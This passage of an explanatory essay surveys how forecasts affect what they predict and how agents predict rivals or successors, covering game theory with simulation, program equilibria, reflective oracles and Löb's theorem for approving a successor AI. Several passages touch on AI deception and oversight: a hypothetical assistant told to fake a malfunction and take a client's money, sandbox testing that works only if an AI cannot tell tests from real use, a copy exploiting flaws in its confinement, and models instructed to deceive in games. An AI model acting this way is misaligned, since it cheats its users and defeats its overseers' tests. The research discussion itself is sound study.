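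It is easiest to see with a single agent. Let p be the announced probability that the agent will do something, and f(p) the actual probability once the agent has heard the announcement. The forecast is right if

f(p) = p.

If f is continuous (it has no sudden jumps), there is always at least one such p, where f(p) = p. Because f(p) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so the difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1.

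Suppose Ben often goes to the same bar on Fridays but dislikes being predictable. If the barman says that he is sure not to come, the chance that he comes is 90%. If the barman says that he is certain to come, it is only 30%. In between, the chance falls steadily:

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

If the barman announces a probability p that Ben will come, Ben will come with probability 0.9 − 0.6p. The announcement is accurate when p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625, or 56.25%.

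The barman could also find this number by trial and error. If he announces 90%, the true figure is 36%. If he then announces 36%, the true figure is 68.4%, and if he announces that, it is about 49%. Each error is 60% of the size of the one before, so the forecasts approach 56.25%. He would need many Fridays at each stage to measure the true figure. This method does not always work. If f(p) were 1 − p, the right forecast would be 50%, but a barman who started at 90% would alternate between 90% and 10% for ever.

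Now suppose that Ben comes with a probability of 90% if the announced chance is below 50%, and with a probability of 30% otherwise. No forecast is right, because any forecast below 50% is too low and any other is too high. A fully contrapredictive agent is the extreme case, with 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 30%.

Even a slight blurring of the threshold restores a solution. If Ben sometimes mishears the figure by a point or two, f becomes steep but continuous, and some forecast close to 50% is right. But a forecast of roughly even odds may not help a barman decide how many staff to hire, and he could have made a much better one by keeping it from Ben.

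The opposite problem arises when announcing a forecast makes it more likely to come true. If depositors hear that everyone will withdraw their money from a bank, they may rush to withdraw theirs, and if they hear that nobody will, they may leave it there, so either forecast could turn out right. Rummens and Cuypers mention an agent that always does what someone has predicted, so every prediction announced to it is correct. In such cases the forecaster is partly choosing what will happen, and a record of accurate forecasts does not show that it understood the agent.

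### How realistic are the assumptions?

Harel argues that reactions are often discontinuous. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can only be a multiple of 10%, so it cannot vary smoothly with the forecast. Newspapers round a forecast of 42.8752% to 43%, and voters react to the rounded figure. Shoppers may treat $40 as very different from $39.99.

These examples show that the proof does not always apply, but not that every forecast will be badly wrong. If the jumps in f are small, there is always a forecast that misses by no more than the size of a jump. In an election with a million voters, a jump of one vote hardly matters. A jump of 60 percentage points, like Ben's, leaves no good forecast.

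The forecaster also has to know f, and people may react in ways that nobody could have foreseen. Harel imagines a physicist who announces that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days, after correctly establishing that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer hears this and invents a way to stop it. The physicist would have needed to foresee the invention to allow for that reaction.

Some agents may deliberately try to make a forecast fail. Grunberg and Modigliani accepted that no announced forecast can succeed against such agents, but thought this had little practical importance. Harel suggests that it may happen when governments control prices. An official forecasts how much wheat farmers will grow at the controlled price, and the farmers grow less to create a shortage and discredit the price. This is plausible, but Harel offers no confirmed case and acknowledges that farmers or firms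 would try to hide such behaviour. Shortages under price controls also have other explanations.

Machine-learning researchers now study forecasts that change what they predict, which they call "performative prediction". For example, a bank may charge a customer more interest because its model predicts that the customer will probably not repay, and the higher payments then make default more likely. A model is called performatively stable if it still fits the data best after people have reacted to its use. Ben's 56.25% is the equivalent here. If people's reactions are mild enough, developers can often reach a stable model by repeatedly retraining on new data, much as the barman could approach the right forecast week by week.

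A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one available. Suppose a forecaster could announce either a 50% or a 98% chance that a typical depositor will withdraw their money from a bank, and that either announcement would prove correct once made. The second makes each depositor much easier to predict, but it also ruins the bank. A forecaster paid only for accuracy therefore has a reason to prefer the second.

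### Secret, delayed and self-consistent forecasts

The simplest solution is to keep the forecast secret. Takács gives the example of someone who writes down how Jacob will vote and posts the note to him so that he reads it only after voting. Secrecy fails if the agent can work out the forecast or guess it from what the predictor does. A manager who expects a strike and starts hiring replacements effectively reveals the forecast to the staff. Secrecy works best for a predictor who can wait until the agent has acted, or prepare without the agent noticing.

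A predictor can also delay publication until the agent can no longer react. Many countries ban broadcasters from publishing exit polls until voting ends. The poll is still useful then because the votes have not been counted, and voters can no longer make it wrong by voting differently. But this works only if there is a gap between the agent's last chance to react and the moment people would otherwise learn the result, and with Ismael's box that gap is a fraction of a second.

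Sometimes the agents themselves need the forecast. A motorway authority predicts delays to help drivers plan, so it has to publish its predictions. If it announces a long delay, many drivers will take another road and the delay may never happen. The authority needs a figure that will still be right after drivers have heard it, and to find one it needs records of how they responded to earlier announcements. If it has only ever announced delays of ten to twenty minutes, those records won't show what drivers would do if it announced two hours.

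## Predicting a rival that can also simulate or randomise

A rival often gains when the predictor is mistaken. It may simulate the predictor in turn, or choose at random so that a simulation reveals only the odds. Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. A strategy can involve chance, such as shooting each penalty to the left with a probability of 60%.

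### Paying to simulate a rival

In the simplest case, only one player can simulate. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, start with an ordinary game in which two players choose their actions at the same time. They turn it into a simulation game by giving one player, the simulator, an extra option. For a cost c, the simulator can learn exactly what the target is about to do and then make the best reply. If the target has chosen action b, this option is worth

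max u₁(a, b) − c,

where u₁(a, b) is the simulator's payoff from action a, and the maximum is over all the actions open to the simulator. The target doesn't find out whether anyone has simulated it.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it will make a profit of $50,000, which Alice and the company will share equally. But the company may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice cannot check, and the company would steal the money if it could count on her trust, so she turns down the offer.

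The company then shares some of the AI's code. Alice can now hire a programmer for $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. The table shows what Alice and the company gain in each case, in thousands of dollars, with Alice's gain first.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

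In the equilibrium where Alice and the company do business, both choose at random. If the company always cooperated, Alice could save the $7,000 by trusting it without simulating, and the company would then gain by defecting.

Let d be the probability that the company defects. Blind trust earns Alice 25(1 − d) − 100d on average, and simulation earns her 25(1 − d) − 7. She will randomise between them only if they earn the same, so 100d = 7 and d = 7%. The company earns 25 by cooperating, whatever Alice does. If Alice trusts blindly with probability t, the company earns 150t on average by defecting. It will randomise only if 150t = 25, or t = 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6.

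Alice's average gain is 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, or $16,250, and the company's is $25,000. Without simulation, both would have gained nothing. The company still robs her in about 1.2% of cases, when it defects and she doesn't check.

In other equilibria, the company defects at least 72% of the time. Even simulation would then cost Alice more than it earns her, so she walks away without simulating. The company gets nothing no matter what it does, so it has no reason to change.

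The example also assumes that Alice simulates the same AI that will manage her money. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a company could give her fake code or change the code afterwards. The AI must also be unable to tell the sandbox from real use.

### Why cheaper simulation need not mean more of it

If the programmer halves the fee to $3,500, Alice still simulates with probability 5/6 in equilibrium, because that probability depends only on what the company gains by cooperating and by stealing, and the fee affects neither. The company does change its behaviour. It now defects 3.5% of the time, and Alice's average gain rises to $20,625.

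In any equilibrium where the simulator only sometimes simulates, the information must be worth exactly what it costs. At the original fee, simulation saves Alice $100,000 in 7% of cases, for an average of $7,000, which equals the fee. She would always simulate if the company defected more often, and never if it defected less often.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in general, except at a limited number of threshold costs where the equilibrium can change suddenly. Between thresholds, the simulator's strategy stays the same and the target's changes in proportion to the cost. Alice's case has a threshold at $20,000. Above it, the company would have to defect more than 20% of the time to make simulating worthwhile, and at that rate Alice would rather walk away. If someone paid Alice to simulate, she would always do it and the company would always cooperate.

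### When simulation helps and when it hurts

Simulation helps both players when they fail to cooperate only because the simulator cannot trust the target. Suppose that both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the target could commit to an action in advance. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the option to simulate then creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount and that the simulator never has two equally good replies that affect the target differently.

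When one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. For example, if the target picks a number and has to pay whenever the simulator guesses it, the target wants simulation to be as expensive as possible.

More surprisingly, the ability to simulate can hurt the simulator. In the following game, the simulator chooses up or down and the target chooses left or right, with the simulator's payoff first:

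| | Target goes left | Target goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator goes up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator goes down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the target does better by going left whatever the simulator does. The simulator can work this out, so it goes down and gets 2. But a target that expects the simulator to see its choice has to consider the reply. Going left would get the target 1, because the simulator would go down, while going right would get it 2, because the simulator would go up. The target therefore goes right, and the simulator gets only 1. Free simulation adds this outcome as a second equilibrium, and if someone pays the simulator to simulate, it becomes the only equilibrium.

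Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two people could start a business together and make 100 each. One would then protect their share with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it, but a wrong guess would mean prison, so without simulation they start the business and the partner doesn't guess. If the partner could easily simulate the choice of password, the partner would learn it and steal the money. The password's owner would expect this and refuse to start the business.

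There is probably no fast way to tell, for games in general, which of these effects simulation will have. Kovařík and colleagues show that deciding whether simulation creates an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every existing one is co-NP-hard. But when simulating lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly, and no two outcomes give a player the same payoff by coincidence, a computer can usually find all the equilibria quickly.

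### Rivals that use unpredictable random numbers

So far, we have assumed that a simulation reveals the target's exact action, even if the target chose it at random. This is realistic if the simulator has the target's random numbers, but the target could get them from a physical source that nobody can predict. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study the case where simulation reveals only the probability of each action.

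In rock-paper-scissors, a simulator who can foresee the rival's random numbers wins every time, but one who learns only that the rival will play each move with probability one third gains nothing. Randomising protects the rival only if it happens after the simulation. If the rival randomly picks one of three robots to play for them, each with its own fixed move, simulating the chosen robot reveals its move.

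Unpredictable randomness also ruins the solution to the trust game. In the 2024 version, Bob sends a robot to do business with Alice. If she trusts it and it cooperates, each of them gains $20,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains the same amount. Simulation costs $2,000. If the robot cooperates with probability p, trusting it earns Alice, in thousands of dollars,

20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100.

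If Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates, he would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after seeing the simulation. The same reasoning lets him lower p, the robot's probability of cooperating, even further. Alice recovers the cost of the simulation only if p is at least 85%, but she has already spent the $2,000 when she decides whether to trust the robot. She will then trust any robot for which her expected gain, 120p − 100 in thousands of dollars, is not negative, so Bob can lower p to 83.3%. Trust then earns her nothing on average, and the simulation has cost her $2,000. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and the only equilibrium is again for her to walk away.

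The outcome improves if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose she can register the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks without the robot knowing. Each of them then gains only $10,000 if the robot cooperates, but the robot can steal only $25,000 if it defects. If the robot cooperates with probability p, partial trust earns her 10p − 25(1 − p) = 35p − 25 thousand dollars. This equals the value of full trust when 85p = 75, or p = 88.2%. Bob chooses this probability because if his robot cooperated less often, Alice would switch to partial trust after simulating it, which would be worse for him. At 88.2%, full trust earns her about $5,900 on average, more than the simulation costs.

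In the resulting equilibrium with these payoffs, Bob usually sends this robot, but 8% of the time he sends one that always defects. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. On average, she gains about $3,400 and he gains about $17,200.

It matters that the robot cannot see what Alice has done. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the target sees the simulator's move before acting, a simulation that reveals only the target's probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both. They also find that randomness the simulator cannot predict can help when cooperation depends on privacy. The business partner with the password, for example, could safely allow a simulation that revealed only that the password would be random.

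### Programs that simulate each other

If both players can simulate, each simulation may have to contain another. Researchers usually study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With a common set of payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single ordinary game both defect, although both would get more if they both cooperated.

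In a program game, each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Two players can cooperate by both submitting the same program, one that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Neither can then gain by submitting anything else. But a version with one extra blank line would count as a different program, so it and the original would defect against each other.

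A more sensible program would respond to what the other program does, for example by running it and copying its action. If both players submit programs like this, program A simulates program B, which simulates program A, and so on without end, so neither ever acts.

Caspar Oesterheld published a solution in 2019. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, calls it the ε-grounded Fair Bot. When two of these programs meet, each new simulation has another chance of ending the regress. The probability that exactly k programs run, counting the original, is

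ε(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹,

and the average number is 1/ε. If ε is 5%, an average of 20 programs run, so there are 19 simulations inside the original. The innermost program cooperates without looking, the one that is simulating it copies that action, and so on outwards until the original cooperates too.

A program that always defects gains little against the Fair Bot. With ε at 5%, the Fair Bot cooperates with it only 5% of the time, so the defector earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. A smaller ε would reduce the defector's earnings further but require more simulation.

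Other programs cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Oesterheld shows that they also cooperate with the ε-grounded Fair Bot, so two players don't have to agree on a method beforehand. But it may be impossible in practice to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas simulating it only requires running it.

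### More than two programs

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that each simulation then creates 2 − 2ε new ones on average, where ε is the chance that a program acts without simulating anyone. If ε is 5%, each simulation creates an average of 1.9 more, so the tenth level contains more than 600 on average, and there is about a 95% chance that the process never ends.

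A program could avoid this by simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, but it might then misinterpret the result. The 2024 paper gives an example in which players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can fine one of them by moving 3 from that player to the other. If players 2 and 3 both cooperate and neither is fined, each player gets 6.

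Suppose player 2 defects. Player 2 still gets 8 after a fine, so the fine alone is not enough to deter defection. If player 3 also defects, player 2 gets only 5, but player 1 then has to fine whichever of the two started it. Simulating player 2 alone shows that player 2 defects, but not whether this is punishment for something player 3 did in an earlier simulation.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating. Otherwise it simulates all the programs several times, each time removing some numbers from the start of the list so that the simulated programs get a smaller count. Because the count always falls, the process must end. The program also gets a complete history of what every program did at each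 step, as if they had been playing the game repeatedly.

With this shared randomness, programs can reach almost every possible equilibrium outcome. The players must have strategies that produce the outcome, and each must get more than the others could hold them to by acting against them. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no program that relies on simulation can reach all of these outcomes. Such programs can still reach them in games where each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's action. The example with the fines is such a game, so all three players can cooperate in it.

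### Watching a joint simulation

Two agents could watch a single simulation of them both instead of simulating each other separately. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that has both agents' code, runs a simulated Prisoner's Dilemma between them and shows them the result before they play the real game.

A single simulation is not enough to sustain cooperation. Agents that have just watched one know they are in the real game and nobody will react to what they do next, so they defect. Cooperating in the simulation doesn't help, because the real agents will defect anyway.

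The solution is to give the simulated agents the same device, so that they also watch a simulation before they act, and so on. To stop this from going on forever, the device has a small chance, such as 1%, of not running each new simulation. Agents at every level see the same kind of thing, so no agent can tell whether it is real. However many simulations an agent has watched, the probability that it is in the real game is 1%.

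Suppose each agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection in one of the simulations. An agent that defects gets 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it will see the defection and defect too, so its real counterpart will get 1. With a 1% chance of being real, defecting is worth 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 on average, while cooperating is worth 3. This assumes that simulated agents care only about what happens in the real world, which is plausible for an AI system whose designer wants real results.

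Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. Results about repeated games therefore apply here too, including the undesirable ones. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and one agent can force the other to accept an unfair deal, such as letting it defect whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. An agent that expected such a deal could refuse to use the device.

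### Learning to predict a rival by watching it

Most players have neither a copy of their rival nor its code, so they have to learn from its past behaviour. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that two perfectly rational players may never learn to predict each other this way.

The example is the game of matching pennies. Every day, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins a prize if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The prizes are things like ice cream and crisps, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. Each player tries to predict the probability that the other will choose heads, then makes the best reply to that prediction.

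The argument is easiest to follow when the players care only about the current round. Suppose each player is certain what they will do and can also predict the other's choice. The player who wants the coins to differ would then turn their coin over, like the contrapredictive agents of the previous section. So for both predictions to be good, at least one player must be choosing at random.

But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails are exactly equally good. For example, if the player expects the other to choose heads with probability 12.7%, the values of the four possible prizes must make heads and tails equally good at exactly that probability. The prediction can depend only on the player's initial beliefs and the rounds so far, and only a finite number of histories are possible by any given day. If the prize values are drawn from a continuous range, the chance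 that they balance exactly for any of those predictions is zero. So on any given day, at least one player is making a bad prediction.

The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to give each of their actions some chance. Each payoff also includes a small random amount, fixed before the first round and known only to the player who receives it. Foster and Young say that a player learns to predict if

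(1/T) Σ |pₜ − qₜ|² → 0

as the number of rounds T increases, where pₜ is the player's forecast for round t and qₜ contains the true probabilities of the rival's actions. A player can thus make occasional mistakes if they become rare enough. The theorem is that, for almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict, whatever their initial beliefs and whatever method they use to learn. The players also fail to come close to an equilibrium.

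In the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, the mistakes occur "a positive fraction of the time", which need not mean every round. An observer may also see a regular pattern that does not help the players. For example, if each player always makes the best reply to how often the other has chosen heads so far, the long-run frequencies converge to the equilibrium frequencies, but the players keep mispredicting individual rounds.

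The proof depends on perfect rationality. A player who tossed a coin whenever heads and tails were almost equally good would choose at random much more often, and the argument would not apply. Real people and AI models are not perfectly rational, so the theorem does not rule out that they can learn to predict each other.

### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a much more hopeful conclusion in 1993. They considered players who start with a probability for each strategy their rival might be using and update these probabilities after every round. If each player gives the rival's true strategy a positive probability, however small, each will learn to predict the other's play. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth.

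It is hard to find beliefs that satisfy this condition. Suppose each player of matching pennies believes that the other chooses heads with some fixed but unknown probability. The best reply to such a belief is nearly always to choose heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others, depending on what has happened so far. Neither player then has a fixed probability of choosing heads, so each has ruled out the strategy the other is using.

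Each player needs to consider a set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each strategy is to cooperate until a certain round, or until someone defects, and then to defect for ever. But a player who considers only these strategies cannot predict a rival who does anything else.

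A player could include more rivals by considering every strategy that a computer program could carry out, but no ordinary program could then find the best reply, because that means weighing up all possible programs, including some that never finish. The player's own strategy is therefore outside the set, and a rival who thinks in the same way will have ruled out that strategy.

### How reflective oracles escape the regress

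In 2015, researchers proposed a way round this problem called the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs heads greater than p?" The programs may use random numbers and consult the oracle themselves. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

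This last rule defeats the diagonal argument. Imagine a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting heads is greater than 50%, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. As in the halting problem, a definite yes or a definite no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program's probability of outputting heads is exactly 50%, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random. The oracle treats programs that never output anything as if they had some definite probability of each output.

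Players who can consult such an oracle don't have to simulate each other endlessly, because they can ask it about a rival who is asking it about them. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies available to programs with an oracle include every ordinary computable strategy and the best replies to reasonable beliefs about which of these strategies a rival is using. This solves the grain of truth problem for a very large set of rivals.

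A 2016 conference paper used reflective oracles for this purpose but, according to the 2025 paper, did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2025 paper proves that players in a known, repeated game come arbitrarily close to playing an equilibrium. It also covers players who do not know the rules. Each of these players picks a theory of the game and the other players at random, favouring likelier theories, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The probability that each player's strategy is nearly the best available approaches 100%.

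These results are consistent with Foster and Young's theorem, which is about almost all payoffs from a continuous range. The results of Wyeth and colleagues require payoffs that a program can calculate, and there are so few of these that a random draw from the range has zero probability of producing one.

No program can act as a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues can offer at best a limit-computable oracle, which means that a program can calculate a series of approximations that approach the right answers, but nobody can tell how close it is at any point. All the players also have to consult the same oracle. The theory therefore shows that mutual prediction is consistent, but not that a real computer could do it before a deadline.

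*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can learn about its rival by observing itself. If two copies of the same AI model play the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each can expect the other to make the same choice, so each has a reason to cooperate. The agents expect some similarity from the start, because they assign higher probability to worlds that are simpler to describe, and two similar agents are simpler to describe than two different ones.

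Whether this is a good reason to cooperate is controversial. A copy's choice is evidence of what the other copy will do, but doesn't cause the other's choice. Meulemans and colleagues think a rational agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. Others think it should consider only what its action will cause, in which case each copy should defect. Both sides can accept that the two copies will probably do the same thing, but they disagree about how an agent should use that prediction.

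### Language models that read each other's code

Until recently, program games were almost entirely theoretical, because people had to write and analyse every program by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models do both.

The researchers first tested whether the models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. For each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they asked whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 87.6% right. It still got 84.2% right when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Some smaller models did worse than chance when they answered at once but much better when told to reason step by step; Mistral Small,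 for example, improved from 40.2% to 79.7%. The models as a group were less accurate on programs that used random numbers.

The models predicted what the programs would do without running them. The researchers found the right answers by running each program for ten rounds, which is a better method for anyone who has the code and a computer. Reading the code is more useful when running it would take too long, or when the question covers more situations than anyone could simulate. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

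In a second experiment, copies of the open model Kimi K2 played against each other by writing programs. Each match had ten stages, and at each stage each model wrote a program that played ten rounds. From the second stage on, each model could first read the program the other had used in the previous stage. The programs could also read each other's code while running. Some models had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other, and some to deceive when it helped.

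The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. Even so, GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the programs written after the first stage as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. The models were apparently predicting their opponents between stages and writing programs that responded to the opponent's moves instead of its code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

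The models also played a game in which two players collect coins on a grid, and each loses points if the other takes coins of its colour. One of the models instructed to deceive wrote a program that simulated its opponent. For each possible move, the program worked out how a greedy opponent would reply, then chose the move with the best result. It used this simple approximation even though the opponent's code was available.

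Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate which kind of model would spread if successful ones became more common. In the coin game, the models that only maximised their score always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive models could take over, depending on how common each was at the start. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner warn that the models' training data probably included strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that real rivals seldom show each other all their code.

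## Predicting a successor or a more capable agent

A child can predict a chess program's moves, even those no grandmaster could predict, by running a second copy of the program on the same position. A weak predictor can predict a much stronger agent in this way only if the agent already exists and the predictor has its code. AI developers can do this with existing models, but they also have to decide what to train before they can test it.

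### When the successor already exists

Running a more capable system takes time and computing power. If a new AI agent needs a month on ten thousand chips to design a drug, its developers need about as much time and as many chips to see what a copy would do.

Running a copy of the agent can also be dangerous, because the copy has all the abilities of the original. If the agent could find a flaw in the software that confines it, the copy could do so during the test. Even a copy with no network connection produces text that people read and may act on.

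The developers may also fail to understand the result. If the simulated successor writes a 50,000-line program to control a power grid, the developers know exactly what it would write but may be unable to tell whether the program will cause a blackout. The problem is smaller when a machine can check the answer. For example, a computer can verify each line of a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, however clever the system that found it.

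### Vingean uncertainty

Science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. His editor replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, explains the difficulty with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. If its programmers could have worked out each of its moves in their heads, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves by playing those moves. They could not, but they had good reason to expect Deep Blue to win because they had designed it to search for winning moves.

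Vingean uncertainty is being unsure what a capable agent will do but fairly sure what it will achieve. Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to explain how someone can predict the result of a game better than its moves. On every turn, you write down how likely you think the chess program Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If you usually give the best move a probability of 60%, RandomBlue will play something worse about 16 times in a 40-move game.

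If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect a worse result than you did before the move, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

This kind of prediction requires knowing what the agent is trying to do and having evidence that the agent is good at doing it. It also covers only the outcomes that are part of the goal. An AI system that is very good at shortening a hospital's waiting list will probably shorten it, but it might do so by treating more patients or by turning patients away.

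A predictor who doesn't know an agent's goal can still make some predictions, because the same means serve many goals. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine full of superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. In very simple situations there is no uncertainty, because an ordinary person already knows the best move. For example, even a superhuman intelligence can't beat a competent player at noughts and crosses.

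### Does unpredictability make safety impossible?

In an essay for a prize competition on the future of AI, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting AI systems is a more basic problem than giving them the right goals, and may be unsolvable for systems cleverer than people. They don't think knowing a system's goal solves the problem. Nobody knows how to write a goal directly into a modern AI system. If the goal is just a summary of how the system tends to behave, people have to predict its behaviour before they can know its goal. If the goal is something the system learned in training, they can't be sure what it learned. For example, a robot trained to find the red square in a maze might have learned to like red floors, and start painting everything red once it has some paint.

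This is a good reason not to take a system's goal for granted. But people regularly infer someone's goals from their behaviour in some situations and use those goals to predict their behaviour in others. Such inferences can be wrong, as Bellot and colleagues showed for agents in new environments, but they are much better than nothing.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also have an argument that certain prediction is impossible:

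1. No intelligent agent can be certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through.
2. If a simple procedure could establish for certain that an agent will act safely, a sufficiently intelligent agent could run the procedure on itself.
3. The agent would then know the result of its own thinking in advance, so no such procedure exists.

Safety can depend on what an agent can do as well as on what it decides, which the argument leaves out. For example, the AI system that recommends doses for the drug pump can know that the pump's software caps them and still have to work out which dose to recommend. The procedure also need not be simple. It could be a complete copy of the agent, which the agent could not use as a shortcut. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a predictor as complex as the agent might itself be dangerous, which is a reason to run the copy in a sandbox.

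They accept that their argument does not rule out probabilistic forecasts. Without thinking it over, a person can be fairly sure they won't have ice cream for dinner. But they believe that when human survival is at stake, such forecasts need a provable margin of error, which nobody can yet provide for advanced AI. This is their most convincing point, and it supports delaying the use of such systems more than giving up on safety research. They say their argument should not discourage that research.

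### Approving a successor without simulating it

An AI system may one day have to decide whether to build or switch on a more capable successor. It cannot simulate everything the successor will do, so it has to reason about the successor in general terms, which researchers call Vingean reflection.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple version in 2013, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises. Each agent acts only when it has proved that the action will achieve its goal, and one possible action is to build the next agent. Suppose agent A runs a chemical plant and wants to hand over to a faster agent, B, that follows the same rule. A would like to reason like this:

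1. B will open a valve only if it has proved that opening it is safe.
2. Whatever B proves is true.
3. Therefore, B will open a valve only if it is safe.

The problem is in the second step. If A and B use the same formal system F (a set of axioms and rules for proving statements, including the facts of arithmetic), A has to prove within F that F's proofs can be trusted.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that a consistent system can do this only for statements it can already prove. Let □P mean "F can prove P". *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* states the theorem as follows:

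If F proves □P → P, then F proves P.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if F can prove L, then P is true". Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences.

1. Suppose F can prove L. It can then also prove that it can prove L, because checking a proof is mechanical. From L and the fact that L is provable, it can derive P. F can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
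2. We assumed that F proves □P → P. Putting the two together, F proves □L → P. But this is what L states, so F has proved L.
3. F can therefore prove □L as well, and from L and □L it can derive P.

Let P be "opening valve 7 is safe". A can prove "if B proves that valve 7 is safe, then it is safe" only if A can already prove that valve 7 is safe. A would have to do B's work for every valve, which defeats the purpose of building B. If A could prove that F is right about every statement, including "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem F would prove that 0 = 1. Giving B a stronger system would not help, because A would then have to vouch for everything F can prove and more.

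A can still check any particular proof that B shows it, but switching B on requires A to endorse all of B's future judgements at once, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains. The paper suggests letting B prove things but not act. A could then check each proof and open the valve itself, but B would have to wait for A every time.

### Partial ways round the obstacle

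A system can often prove that a weaker system is reliable, so A could build a successor that uses weaker axioms. That successor could build one with weaker axioms still, and so on. But each generation can prove less than the one before, even if it runs faster, and people usually want a successor that can prove more.

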